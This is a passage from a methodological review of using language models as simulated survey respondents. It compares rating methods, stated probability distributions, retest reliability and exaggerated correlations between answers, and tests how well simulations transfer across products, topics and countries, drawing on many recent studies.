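A language model therefore read the free text more accurately. Vera Pichardo was the only human rater. He considered about 14 of his 69 ratings debatable, so he estimates that no method could be expected to match more than 87% to 90% of them. By that standard, Claude had little room to improve. The OpenAI embedding model is the one Maier and colleagues used.

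The wording of the reference statements had a large effect. In a pilot with 17 replies, formal statements such as "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor" gave 53% exact matches. Statements that sounded more like a customer, such as one beginning "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time", gave 82%. The formal statements shared so much wording that a reply's similarities to all five typically fell within 0.05 of each other. With the more natural statements, the range was about 0.09.

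That 29-point gain amounts to five more correct replies out of 17, so its size is very uncertain. The larger test shows that good reference statements are harder to write for some subjects than others. With the Voyage embeddings, SSR matched 90% of the ratings for satisfaction and 88% for purchase intent, but only 33% for importance. Adding the survey question to each reference statement reduced exact matches from 61% to 54%, because it made the statements more alike.

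Vera Pichardo had Claude write 345 replies, each meant to express a particular rating, and then converted the replies to ratings with both Claude and SSR. Claude recovered the intended rating 73% of the time and SSR 50%. The errors, meaning the differences between the assigned and intended ratings, had a variance of 0.21 for Claude and 0.87 for SSR. He concludes from the lower variance that language models produce artificially precise ratings. But a smaller error variance is an advantage, and it doesn't show that ratings assigned by a model vary less than people's answers do.

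The experiment tested whether a model is biased when it rates its own writing. GPT-4o's errors on Claude's replies had almost the same variance (0.23) as Claude's, so self-rating explains little of the difference. It may still have a small effect, because Claude's ratings were 0.23 points too low on average and GPT-4o's were 0.15 points too low.

Bias matters more when the goal is an average, because random errors mostly cancel out over many replies but bias remains. With 160 replies, SSR's random errors would typically move the average by about 0.07 points, on top of a bias of 0.08. Claude's bias alone is 0.23 points. SSR could therefore estimate average purchase intent better than Claude even if it were worse at reading individual replies, as long as its bias stayed that small for the product in question. For ranking products, bias matters only if it differs between them. Claude's could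 differ, because it was close to zero for replies at the ends of the scale and about 0.66 points for replies meant to express a 2.

These results suggest another explanation for Maier and colleagues' distributions. If follow-up rating measures the opinion in a reply more accurately than SSR but gives a less realistic distribution, the opinions in the replies may have been more concentrated than human opinions. SSR's imprecision would then have masked this by spreading out the ratings. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different replies and different versions of SSR. Having people rate a sample of the simulated replies would show whether it is correct.

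### Reading the model's probabilities

Asking a model for a single answer hides its uncertainty. Suppose a model correctly gives every persona a 22% chance of having visited an emergency room. The best single answer for each persona is no, so the simulated population contains no visitors. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) found this pattern. With two of five models, none of up to 500 simulated Americans had visited an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real respondents.

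One solution is to read the probabilities that a language model computes before it writes each token (a word or part of a word). If the answer options are A to E, the probabilities of those five letters give a distribution over the answers from a single call. But many providers share probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and some share none. The model may also start its reply with "My answer is", in which case the first token's probabilities don't show how likely each option is. The method becomes impractical for questions with hundreds of possible answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airports would take 300 to 900 passes through the model.

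A simpler option is to ask the model to write out the distribution itself, which is usually called a verbalized distribution. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives an example for a question about how much people trust vaccines: 70% "a lot", 20% "somewhat" and 5% for each of the other two options. These numbers can differ from the token probabilities, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases where even the most likely answer differs.

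*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these formats. It covers 32 million simulated answers to four surveys of political attitudes in the US and Germany, using ten open-weight models and eight formats. The table shows how much better five of the formats did than reading the first token's probabilities, in standard deviations of each survey's scores.

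| Format | Matching individuals | Matching groups' distributions | Consistency when the options change form or order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one option | 1.54 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| Reason, then choose | 1.58 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| State a probability for each option | 1.44 | 1.43 | 0.66 |
| Write freely, then choose | 1.44 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Write freely, then state probabilities | 1.27 | 1.10 | 0.93 |

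All five clearly beat token probabilities. They differed little in how well they matched individuals but much more in how well they matched distributions, where asking the model to state a probability for each option worked best. This agrees with Maier and colleagues' table, in which the format also changed the spread more than the ranking. "Write freely, then choose" is essentially follow-up rating, and here it had no overall advantage over choosing an option directly, although it took far more computation.

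Free text did somewhat better on the one survey with five-point scales. It improved the match with individuals by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.015 for choosing an option directly. Three of the surveys asked about vote choice, which has no middling answer like the one that causes trouble on a five-point scale. Ahnert and colleagues didn't test SSR, so their results don't show whether SSR would beat a stated distribution on ratings.

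Token probabilities may do badly because of how developers train chat models. *SimBench* (2025) uses token probabilities for base models, which have learned only to continue text. For models trained to follow instructions, the distributions the model stated were more accurate than token probabilities in every case it tested.

Asking a model to reason first doesn't reliably help. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent gain from reasoning models. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested simulations against an unpublished 2010 experiment on how promotions affect purchases of Korean instant noodles. It found that prompting for explicit reasoning made the simulated distributions less like people's, across model families and sizes.

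### Asking about the population directly

A model can state a distribution for one persona, or it can directly estimate how a whole population would answer. The second method is much cheaper and sometimes more accurate. Doudkin compared the two on three questions that allow several answers, two from an American survey and one from the German part of a European survey, using models that included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each persona had four demographic facts. The figures below are averages over nine combinations of model and question.

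| Method | Average error per option |
|---|---|
| Each persona selects options | 12.4 points |
| One question about the population, repeated 20 times | 6.3 points |
| Each persona states a probability for every option, adjusted to the question's limit | 5.3 points |

The population question beat the personas' selections in all nine combinations. Stated probabilities had a slightly lower average error than the population question but beat it in only four of the nine. A close match to published survey results is therefore weak evidence that a simulation represents individual people, since a single question with no simulated people can match them about as well. The published results may also have been in the models' training data. For three demographic groups with unpublished results, neither approach did better than repeating the national figures.

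The adjustment in the last row was necessary because the German question let people choose at most two of 16 options. Real respondents' choices added up to 192%. Two models stated probabilities that added up to 620% and 760%, and before the adjustment these probabilities did worse than the personas' selections. Stated probabilities need at least a basic check against the rules of the question.

Other comparisons from 2026 mostly favor stated distributions, but the result depends on the model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found stated distributions more accurate than repeated simulation for most general-purpose models, but less accurate for models trained on data from behavioral experiments. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when it simulated individuals and last when it stated distributions. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compared models with a survey in four European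 countries. For Mistral and Terra, direct estimates of the gap between younger and older adults were closer to the survey than simulated ones in every country. For DeepSeek, simulation estimated the gap better, though many of its simulated answers for older adults were invalid. Direct estimation gave better group averages for DeepSeek.

Maier and colleagues didn't ask their models to estimate how a population would rate each product. Comparing the two methods is important for anyone who only wants to rank ideas, because it would show whether simulating thousands of consumers adds anything to asking for 57 estimates, one per product.

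### Probabilities as a model's main output

Some newer systems return probabilities by design. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested one of these, a commercial decision model called Jev, on two-option questions from Pew surveys. When asked what share of a population would give an answer, Jev was within about 2 percentage points on two of six questions and off by more than 13 points on three others. For example, it predicted that 57% of people would say men and women are similar in their approach to parenting, but the actual survey figure was 33.5%.

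The errors were sometimes larger for specific groups. Jev predicted that 16% of men who described themselves as having traditional values would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, but 56% did. A numerical probability can be badly wrong even when it looks precise, so it needs to be checked against human answers like any other simulated response.

Studies that use probabilities also have to decide how to turn them into an answer. In an example from *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an earlier version of Jev predicted how a 22-year-old Lithuanian employee would rate her ability to plan her work on a five-point scale. It gave probabilities of 1%, 15%, 53%, 30% and 1% for ratings 1 to 5. Rounding the average of 3.15 and picking the most likely rating both give 3, and both discard the 47% chance that she would answer something else.

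This decision affects how the simulator compares with the human retest. In the invented five-point survey used earlier, suppose a simulator has the exact probability that each person will give each answer. It matches the human retest correlation if it draws one answer at random from those probabilities, but reaches 115% of it from the same information if it reports each person's average answer. A study that reports a realistic distribution from one method and accurate individual predictions from the other hasn't shown that a single set of simulated answers can provide both.

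Asking for a distribution instead of a single answer hasn't fixed the weakness in individual predictions either. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested both formats on four models, the strongest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when the models could express uncertainty, they gave people's real answers a lower probability than a simple demographic baseline did.

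## Checking whether simulated people are as consistent as real ones

So far, the human retest has set a ceiling on how well a simulator can predict people's answers. It can also be a target for the simulation. Simulated people who answer the same question twice should change their answers about as often as real people do.

Matching human consistency matters when researchers treat simulated answers as if they came from a sample of people, for example to plan a study or to see which opinions go together. It doesn't matter if the simulator only has to give its best prediction for each person, because that prediction leaves out noise and should be the same every time.

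Simulated people who answer more consistently than real ones can lead researchers to recruit too few participants. Suppose a company plans to survey the same people before and after they see an advertisement. If answers have variance V and reliability r, noise gives the before-and-after difference a variance of 2V(1 − r), and the number of people needed is proportional to that variance. It is 0.44V at a reliability of 0.78, which is typical for people, and 0.14V at 0.93, the figure for one model discussed below. A company that relied on a pilot with that model would recruit about a third as many people as it needs. Too little consistency is also a problem, because simulated people then seem to change their minds when nothing has happened, and the noise weakens the correlations between their answers.

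### How to retest a simulated person

The simplest method is to send the same prompt again in a new conversation, so that the first answer isn't in the model's context. If the model's probabilities for the answer options are available, one run is enough to calculate reliability. Bang, Kim and Min do this in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, where reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from stable differences between simulated people. The stable part of each simulated person's answer is the average of the options weighted by their probabilities, and the noise is the spread of possible answers around that average.

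Both methods repeat the exact prompt, so a model could pass by reacting to particular words. Rewording the question is a harder test. When Bang and colleagues reworded 14 political questions without changing their meaning, every type of persona they tested became less consistent. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that switching a questionnaire from Lithuanian to English moved the average simulated answer to a question by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 points between repeats in the same language.

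The choice of personas also affects the result. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and ran each of three wordings 50 times. The persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reported symptoms, the wording 0.5%, and unexplained differences between runs 6.8%. But the personas were designed to be very far apart, with average scores of 1, 19 and 29 out of 36. The moderate persona's average ranged from 15 to 21 depending on the wording, which is a large change for prompts meant to be equivalent. A consistency test should therefore use personas about as varied as the people they represent.

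Questionnaires can also miss changes in how a model plays a persona. Over 18-turn conversations, self-reported symptoms hardly changed, but language models' ratings of how strongly the high-symptom personas expressed them fell by 3.5 points. These ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists on 20 sample texts. Simulated interviews therefore need ratings of the text as well as questionnaires, though such ratings are unnecessary for a single survey question.

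### Consistent and wrong

*Plausible but Not Valid* is an audit of 37 models that simulated Lithuanian employees. The 263 real employees had answered 68 questions about change at work, their engagement and their performance. Each persona contained 11 facts about an employee, such as age, job role and how personally relevant they found recent changes at work. To measure consistency, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė simulated 30 of the employees 20 times each with 31 of the models.

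GPT-5.4 had a repeat reliability of 0.93, compared with 0.78 for people. The median model scored 0.87, and 23 of the 31 matched or exceeded the human figure. DeepSeek 3.2 was the least consistent, at 0.52. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other studies, and real changes of mind could have lowered it.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. One 29-year-old woman answered 4 out of 5 to "I don't like changes", the strongest dislike of change among the 30 employees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 2 for her in all 20 runs. On this question, the correlation between people's average simulated answers and their real answers had a mean of only 0.05 across the 31 models. Correlations from 30 people are imprecise, but no model's exceeded 0.26.

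The models seem to have been consistent because they relied heavily on one fact in the persona, which was how relevant the person found recent changes. Simulated people who found the changes less relevant to them disliked change more, with an average correlation of −0.72. Among the real employees, this correlation was only −0.14.

Percentage agreement is not enough to measure consistency, as GPT-5.4-mini's answers to one question show. The model answered 2 in 552 of 560 runs, so two runs for the same person would agree at least 97% of the time. But agreement was high because the model gave almost everyone the same answer. Its reliability on this question, meaning the share of variance that comes from stable differences between people, was only about a third.

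The audit also scored how closely each simulated dataset resembled the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines the distribution of answers, their correlations, the internal consistency of a questionnaire, one chain of effects and differences between groups.

| Source of answers | Similarity to the full human sample | Repeat reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The real answers of 100 of the employees | 0.89 | – |
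| Statistical model fitted to the other 163 | 0.82 | – |
| MiniMax M3 (highest of 37) | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (lowest of 37) | 0.59 | 0.93 |

The statistical model, a Gaussian copula, reproduces how often people give each answer and how their answers correlate. It needs human answers to the same questionnaire, so it can't replace a simulator on a new one. But it did as well as the best language model without using any information about what the questions mean.

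Two of the most consistent models were among the least similar to people, largely because their simulated data exaggerated the indirect effect of attitude to change on performance. People with a better attitude to change tended to be more engaged, and more engaged people tended to perform better. The strength of this indirect effect was 0.16 in the human data and between 0.69 and 1.19 in the data from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models.

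These errors matter if someone uses the simulated data to draw conclusions about people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a regression on each model's simulated employees to predict performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. The average R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. The same regression trained on real employees reached 0.28. Four models matched the human figure, but the similarity score was a poor predictor of which ones would. MiniMax M3, which had the highest similarity score, had an R² of −0.24.

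### Answers that fit together too well

Cronbach's alpha measures a questionnaire's internal consistency, meaning how closely answers to questions about the same trait agree. In Liu and colleagues' study, the average alpha was 0.87 for simulated answers and 0.75 for people's. On a six-question scale, those alphas would mean an average correlation between questions of 0.53 for simulated answers and 0.33 for people's.

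A high alpha in simulated data can mean that the model fails to distinguish between traits that are separate in people, even though researchers usually want alpha to be high. In the Lithuanian audit, alpha was higher than in the human data for 79% of model-scale combinations. By a standard test, 67% of pairs of related scales in the simulated data were too similar to count as measuring different things, compared with 33% in the human data.

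Liu and colleagues found that the correlations between scales were just as exaggerated when they asked the model each question separately. This suggests that the exaggeration doesn't come from the model keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones. They also found that the models with the most exaggerated correlations were the best at predicting individuals, which may be because those models left out noise and relied on real relationships between traits. Even so, their answers could be unsuitable for estimating how strongly the traits are related.

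Simulated political opinions are also too consistent with one another. Bang and colleagues gave three models demographic and political personas and compared their answers with three US surveys. Simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in people's. The newest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the most extreme on every measure, and its answers varied less than half as much within each party as people's did.

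Noise in the human answers explains only part of this. When people retook one survey after ten days, their retest correlations were around 0.7, so removing all the noise would make the human correlations about 1.5 times as strong. GPT-6.1-Sol's correlations on that survey were 4.6 times as strong as people's. Qwen, an open-weight model, had correlations 1.7 times as strong as people's, even though its answers were noisier.

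Other studies have found the same pattern with different models and questions. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with people on 52 attitude questions from the General Social Survey. A single underlying dimension explained more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the human ones, and the simulated answers lacked the smaller patterns in people's opinions.

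In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how strongly personas determine the answers. They simulated 14,000 real respondents from 28 European countries and compared answers to 15 attitude questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona, as a share of human variance | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| Effective number of dimensions in the answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
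| Correlation with the typical answer for that kind of person | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The effective number of dimensions would be 15 if the answers were uncorrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. Noise makes human answers look less correlated, so part of this difference may not reflect people's real opinions. But noise can't explain the whole difference in how much the persona matters. Even if half the variance in people's answers were noise, the persona would explain only 38% of the rest.

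Rerunning the prompts didn't recover the individual differences missing from the simulated answers. The variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation in people's answers that the persona left unexplained. It also couldn't represent lasting differences between people, because each simulated person's answers changed from run to run.

### Stable differences instead of noise

Researchers often respond by making the simulated people more varied. They can raise the temperature, tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or add a life story to the persona. Bang and colleagues tested all three. These changes brought the correlations between issues closer to the human level, but mostly by making the answers more random. With Qwen, reliability fell to between 33% and 59% of the human ten-day figure. Simulated people switched sides on an issue 15% to 18% of the time, about twice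 as often as real people.

Noise in simulated answers can hide an exaggerated correlation between opinions. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.2 in the human data and at 0.4 in the simulated people's stable answers. If noise lowers the reliability of both simulated answers to 0.5, the observed correlation falls to 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The simulation then matches the human data only because the noise cancels the exaggeration.

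Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person stable traits: a level of interest in politics, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue relative to others in the same party. One persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics, is somewhat more conservative than similar people on climate change, and is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. Personas with less interest in politics differ from their party more often. This follows Converse's view that politically engaged people have more consistent ideologies, but the less engaged personas still have stable opinions rather than random ones.

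The researchers also adjusted the models' probabilities in two ways. Sharpening raises each probability to a power and rescales, which makes the likeliest answer more likely. At their chosen setting, when there are two possible answers, a 60% probability for one becomes 94%. Calibration then shifts the answers to match published survey totals for each party.

The traits are random draws, unconnected to the answers of the real person with the same demographics, so they can't help predict what a particular person thinks. They can still make a simulated population more realistic.

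### Comparing simulators at the same reliability

Without a reliability check, the new personas don't look clearly better. On the ten-day survey with Qwen, their correlation error (the difference between the simulated and human correlations across all pairs of questions) was 1.68. Personas with life stories had a lower error, 1.46, but reached only 43% of human reliability, while the new ones reached 95%. Bang and colleagues therefore varied the randomness of each type of persona and compared their errors at 90% of human reliability.

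| Survey and model | Stable traits | Best alternative | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day survey, Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Ten-day survey, Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Federal spending survey, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Federal spending survey, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

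Errors are comparable only within a survey. Stable traits had the lowest error in every row, though the advantage in the last row is small and uncertain. Even a perfect simulator of the population would have some error, because two samples of people differ by chance, and the last column gives that error. The remaining errors are 1.3 to 2.2 times as large.

The method also requires researchers to specify which issues matter. When the personas described positions on only three of five issues, answers on the other two remained as strongly correlated with the rest as before. With GPT-6.1-Sol, whose answers were already at least as consistent as people's, the new personas did better than demographic ones after calibration to overall survey totals but worse after calibration by party. The model applied each stated position to every question on that issue, which made its answers to those questions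 too similar.

Realistic consistency also did not produce realistic reactions to messages. In an experiment with news-style messages about public spending, the relevant messages moved real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. They moved Qwen's simulated people by 0.64 with demographic personas and by 0.39 to 0.48 with stable traits, which is still about four to five times the human effect.

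### A procedure

1. **Measure consistency.** Ask people and simulated people the same questions twice, and calculate the retest correlation for each question. Run the simulation in new conversations, and repeat it with reworded questions. Report the spread between simulated people too, so that a model that gives everyone the same answer doesn't appear reliable.
2. **Match the human level.** Make each simulator more or less random until its reliability is close to the human figure, using one set of respondents to choose the setting and another to report results. This is easiest with models that reveal their probabilities or at least allow changes to the temperature. If a simulator can't reach the human level, report how far away it is.
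3. **Compare accuracy and correlations.** Use the same set of simulated answers for both. Score individual predictions against the item-mean baseline, and compare the correlation error with the error between two human samples.

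## Testing other products, topics and populations

Maier and colleagues' 90% score comes from American surveys about 57 personal-care products. A company that uses the method for insurance, or in India, has to assume that the score will carry over. Maier and colleagues suggest that language models were trained on a lot of discussion of personal-care products, so the method should work in other categories that people write about a lot and less well elsewhere.

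Other studies can test this familiarity hypothesis. If it is right, simulations should be more accurate for well-known brands than for obscure ones, for people whose views are common in the training text than for people whose views are rare there, and for old topics than for events after training. Simulations should also be accurate when the human answers have never been published. If they aren't, earlier successes may have come from recalling published results.

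A simulator that does well in one field can fail in another for at least four reasons. The model may have learned little about the subject, or little about the population. The question may be new even though the subject and the people are familiar. Or the first success may have depended on human results that had leaked into the training data. Most studies change several of these at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure.

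Comparing a simulator's performance across fields also requires a human ceiling for each field. Suppose a simulator's answers correlate at 0.6 with people's stable opinions in two fields. If test-retest reliability is 0.81 in one field and 0.49 in the other, the simulator's answers will correlate with people's measured answers at 0.54 and 0.42, even though it predicts stable opinions equally well in both.

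### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

A direct comparison of famous and obscure brands gave the opposite of the predicted result. In *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 461 Americans who regularly bought soft drinks. They also had GPT-4o answer as each participant, based on a demographic profile. The survey covered four well-known brands (Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Sprite and 7UP) and four much less known ones (Dry, Moxie, Blue Sky and Orangina). Participants selected the brands they knew, would consider and bought, then rated those brands on four seven-point questions.

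The simulated consumers correctly favored the well-known brands, and their selections matched the real participants' about 79% of the time. But their ratings were off by an average of 1.2 points and were too positive, especially for the well-known brands. This is surprising because real people already rate those brands higher, which leaves less room to overrate them.

The simulated answers also varied too little, again mostly for the well-known brands. GPT-4o may have learned that Coca-Cola is popular and therefore give nearly everyone a high opinion of it, which would explain both results. If so, familiarity would help a model rank brands but make it worse at estimating how much people like them. Correlation attainment ignores differences in level, so the soft-drink result doesn't refute the familiarity hypothesis for rankings. It supports the hypothesis only weakly, because telling Coca-Cola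 from Moxie is very easy.

Kaiser and colleagues also tried SSR. It widened the spread of ratings, but not to the human level, and the ratings were still too positive. Maier and colleagues kept a probability for every rating, while Kaiser and colleagues chose only the rating whose reference statements were closest to the reply. This discarded the spread within each reply, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies.

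In a study of musical taste, LLMs exaggerated people's liking for music genres, especially the less popular ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to simulate 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US arts survey that asked whether they liked each of 17 genres. Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, and simulated people liked 40% to 46%. The gap was 9 to 13 percentage points for genres with songs in the Billboard Hot 100 over the previous seven years, and 20 to 32 points for the rest.

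This seems to support the familiarity hypothesis, although chart success is a poor measure of how much a model has read about a genre. Classic rock, for example, counts as unpopular here, even though 51% of respondents liked it, more than any other genre. One of the largest errors was for gospel, which 26% of real people liked, compared with 76% to 89% of simulated people. All three models underestimated how many people like reggae, Latin music, and Asian, African and Middle Eastern music, though mostly by only a few points.

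The models also failed to reproduce which tastes go together. Across the 136 pairs of genres, the strengths of association in the simulated and human data correlated at only 0.06, although their averages were almost the same (0.25 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1). For example, opinions of hip-hop and bluegrass were strongly associated among simulated people (0.61) but almost unrelated among real people (0.07). The measure doesn't show the direction of an association, so the simulated people who liked hip-hop may have tended to dislike bluegrass.

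### Relevant facts in the persona

Kaiser and colleagues and Ma and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same questions twice, so noisier human answers could explain some of the differences between topics. Ahn and colleagues could rule this out with the Twin-2K-500 retest. Their simulator recovered person-by-item signal worth 13.4 percentage points of the variance between people on ten questions about which policies they supported, but only 0.4 points on 29 questions outside the policy task. The signal available to recover was similar, at 55.7 and 49.7 points, so the simulator recovered about 24% of it on the policy questions and less than 1% on the others.

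Unfamiliar subjects are an unlikely cause, because many of the other questions came from famous experiments that were probably in the model's training data. The personas may simply have been more relevant to policy views than to the other questions. An alternative to the familiarity hypothesis, then, is that individual predictions carry over to a new topic when the persona includes closely related facts. Ahn and colleagues note that their comparison can't show whether the personas lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

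A study from Taiwan separates these two possibilities for some political questions. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models each respondent's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey and asked them to predict the respondent's answers to 14 other questions. The prompt also described how the population as a whole answered. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a conventional machine-learning model, on the same information about respondents and on about 960 people's answers to the 14 questions.

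| Subject | Language models' accuracy | Random forest's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Trust in institutions | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Trend in relations with China | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| Liking for one candidate | 24.7% | 33.4% |
| Independence or unification | 23.3% | 56.1% |

The last two questions used an 11-point scale, which makes exact matches harder, so the language models' raw scores exaggerate how much worse they did. The comparison with the random forest is more informative. For the independence question, the persona included the person's national identity and how quickly they wanted independence or unification. The random forest reached 56% using this information, so it was relevant, and the language models failed to use it well. The forest was also trained on other people's answers, but the language models had at least been shown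 the overall distribution.

Independence is also not an obscure subject, since it is the central division in Taiwanese politics. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models evasive on such a sensitive question. But answers from two of the three models varied more than people's did, which doesn't look like evasion by choosing the middle of the scale.

### A new product in a familiar category

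Pandey and Jajoo also studied personal care products, but in India, where 94 women aged 22 to 40 rated three sunscreen concepts: an Ayurvedic one at 499 rupees, one from a dermatologist at 699, and a Korean one at 1,299. The women explained each rating in their own words, and language models coded these explanations into seven reasons, such as price and trust in the evidence, each counting for or against buying the product.

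A regression based on facts about the woman and the product predicted her rating with an average error of 0.86 points. Adding her reasons reduced the error to 0.63. The women gave their reasons after rating the product, so they may partly have been justifying their ratings, but the reasons clearly contained useful information. Pandey and Jajoo then had a model from the GPT-5 family predict the reasons without seeing the women's actual reasons or ratings, and put these predictions into the same regression for 30 difficult cases.

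| Reasons used in the regression | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Reasons from a random other case | 1.85 |
| Simulated | 2.28 |

The predictions were worse with the simulated reasons than with no reasons. Only 21% of the reasons the model listed were ones the real woman had mentioned. Most often, the model repeated the selling points in the product description. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, while a simulated respondent might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. The same tendency could explain why Maier and colleagues' models rated nearly every product favorably when the prompt contained no persona.

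The failure may not be typical in size, because the researchers chose these 30 cases for their difficulty. The study also had no human retest or split-sample ceiling, and three products are too few to test a ranking. But repeating the description is a serious concern for a truly new product, since the model may have little else to go on.

Fine-tuning can help within a product category. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe work by Brand and colleagues in which GPT's estimates of what people would pay for product features were often inaccurate and sometimes had the wrong sign. Fine-tuning on people's choices in the same category corrected the signs and made the amounts roughly accurate. A company launching the first product of its kind can't do this because it has no such choices to train on.

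### Other countries and groups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* used the same models, prompts and scoring for its US and 63-country surveys. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for a single answer, matched 56% of the American answers and 24% of the international ones. The drop may not mean that the simulation is less accurate outside the US, because the US questions had two to four options and most of the international ones had ten. The accuracy of the demographic lookup table also fell, from 59% to 39%.

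The US and international results are much more similar when near misses get partial credit. On questions with ordered answers, Sonnet's average error was 11% larger than the lookup table's in the US and 6% larger internationally. This comparison somewhat favors Sonnet on long scales, because the lookup table predicts the most common answer instead of the median. When both gave full probability distributions, Sonnet's error was 7% larger in the US and 10% larger internationally. The apparent sharp drop in Sonnet's performance outside the US therefore comes largely from the answer scales.

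The benchmark also tested whether a company could use simulated people to find the group with the most extreme attitude. Sonnet chose the wrong group in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Part of this difference arises because some international comparisons required picking one country out of as many as 63. In both settings, the typical gap between groups was more than twice as large among simulated people as among real ones. On a question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated people differed by 74.

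Suchecki and Florès cite a study by C. Wang that used the same European survey as theirs. Naming the country in the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Predictions of individuals remained almost useless, and their accuracy was unrelated to the accuracy of the averages. Suchecki and Florès also cite work by Chen and colleagues on 67,201 people in 74 countries. In that study, the models agreed modestly with individuals and reproduced most differences between demographic groups, but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

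The evidence is mixed on whether simulations are less accurate for groups that wrote less of the training text. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of Singapore, cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues that found simulations there more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. In the music study, by contrast, simulations were slightly less accurate for white, richer and better-educated Americans. For the genres with chart hits, however, they were more accurate for white people. Demographics explained only 6% of the differences in accuracy between respondents.

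The result can also depend on the model. In Maier and colleagues' surveys, both younger and older people were less likely than middle-aged people to say they would buy a product. GPT-4o reproduced both differences, but Gemini reproduced only the one for younger people. A company that sells to retirees should check the score for older people rather than rely on the overall figure.

### New questions on familiar subjects

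Political polls can vary the question while keeping the country and general subject the same. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (2025), Morris, Leff and Enns simulated 1,500 Americans for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. They gave GPT-5 each person's demographics, party, voting history and opinion of tariffs. The simulated result was 11.3 points off on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status. The best version of the simulation came within one point on voting intentions for Congress.

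The same researchers, Morris, Leff and Enns, tried a more elaborate method in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (2026). They drew 1,000 people from census records and used regressions on earlier surveys to assign each a party, an ideology and a past vote. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each answer option on 16 questions. The average error per answer option ranged from 1.8 to 12.8 points.

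These errors aren't directly comparable, because a question with more options spreads the same mistakes over more numbers. Multiplying the error by the number of options and dividing by two gives the share of simulated people who would have to change their answers for the totals to be right. The last column, which is not in the study, shows this share.

| Question | Options | Error per option | Share who would have to change |
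|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Whether the operation in Iran was a good use of money | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 points | 10% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 points | 14% |
| Tax cuts, social spending and the deficit | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| How much people had heard about the strike in Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

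The question about skilled workers looks more than twice as accurate as the one about deportation when measured by error per option, but the difference is much smaller in the last column, where the 2025 immigration question had an error of 11%. Mass deportation was a prominent campaign promise, while the question about skilled workers introduced its policy as part of an "Abundance Agenda" that many respondents may not have heard of. All three immigration questions had errors between 10% and 14%, so the newness of the question can't have mattered much here.

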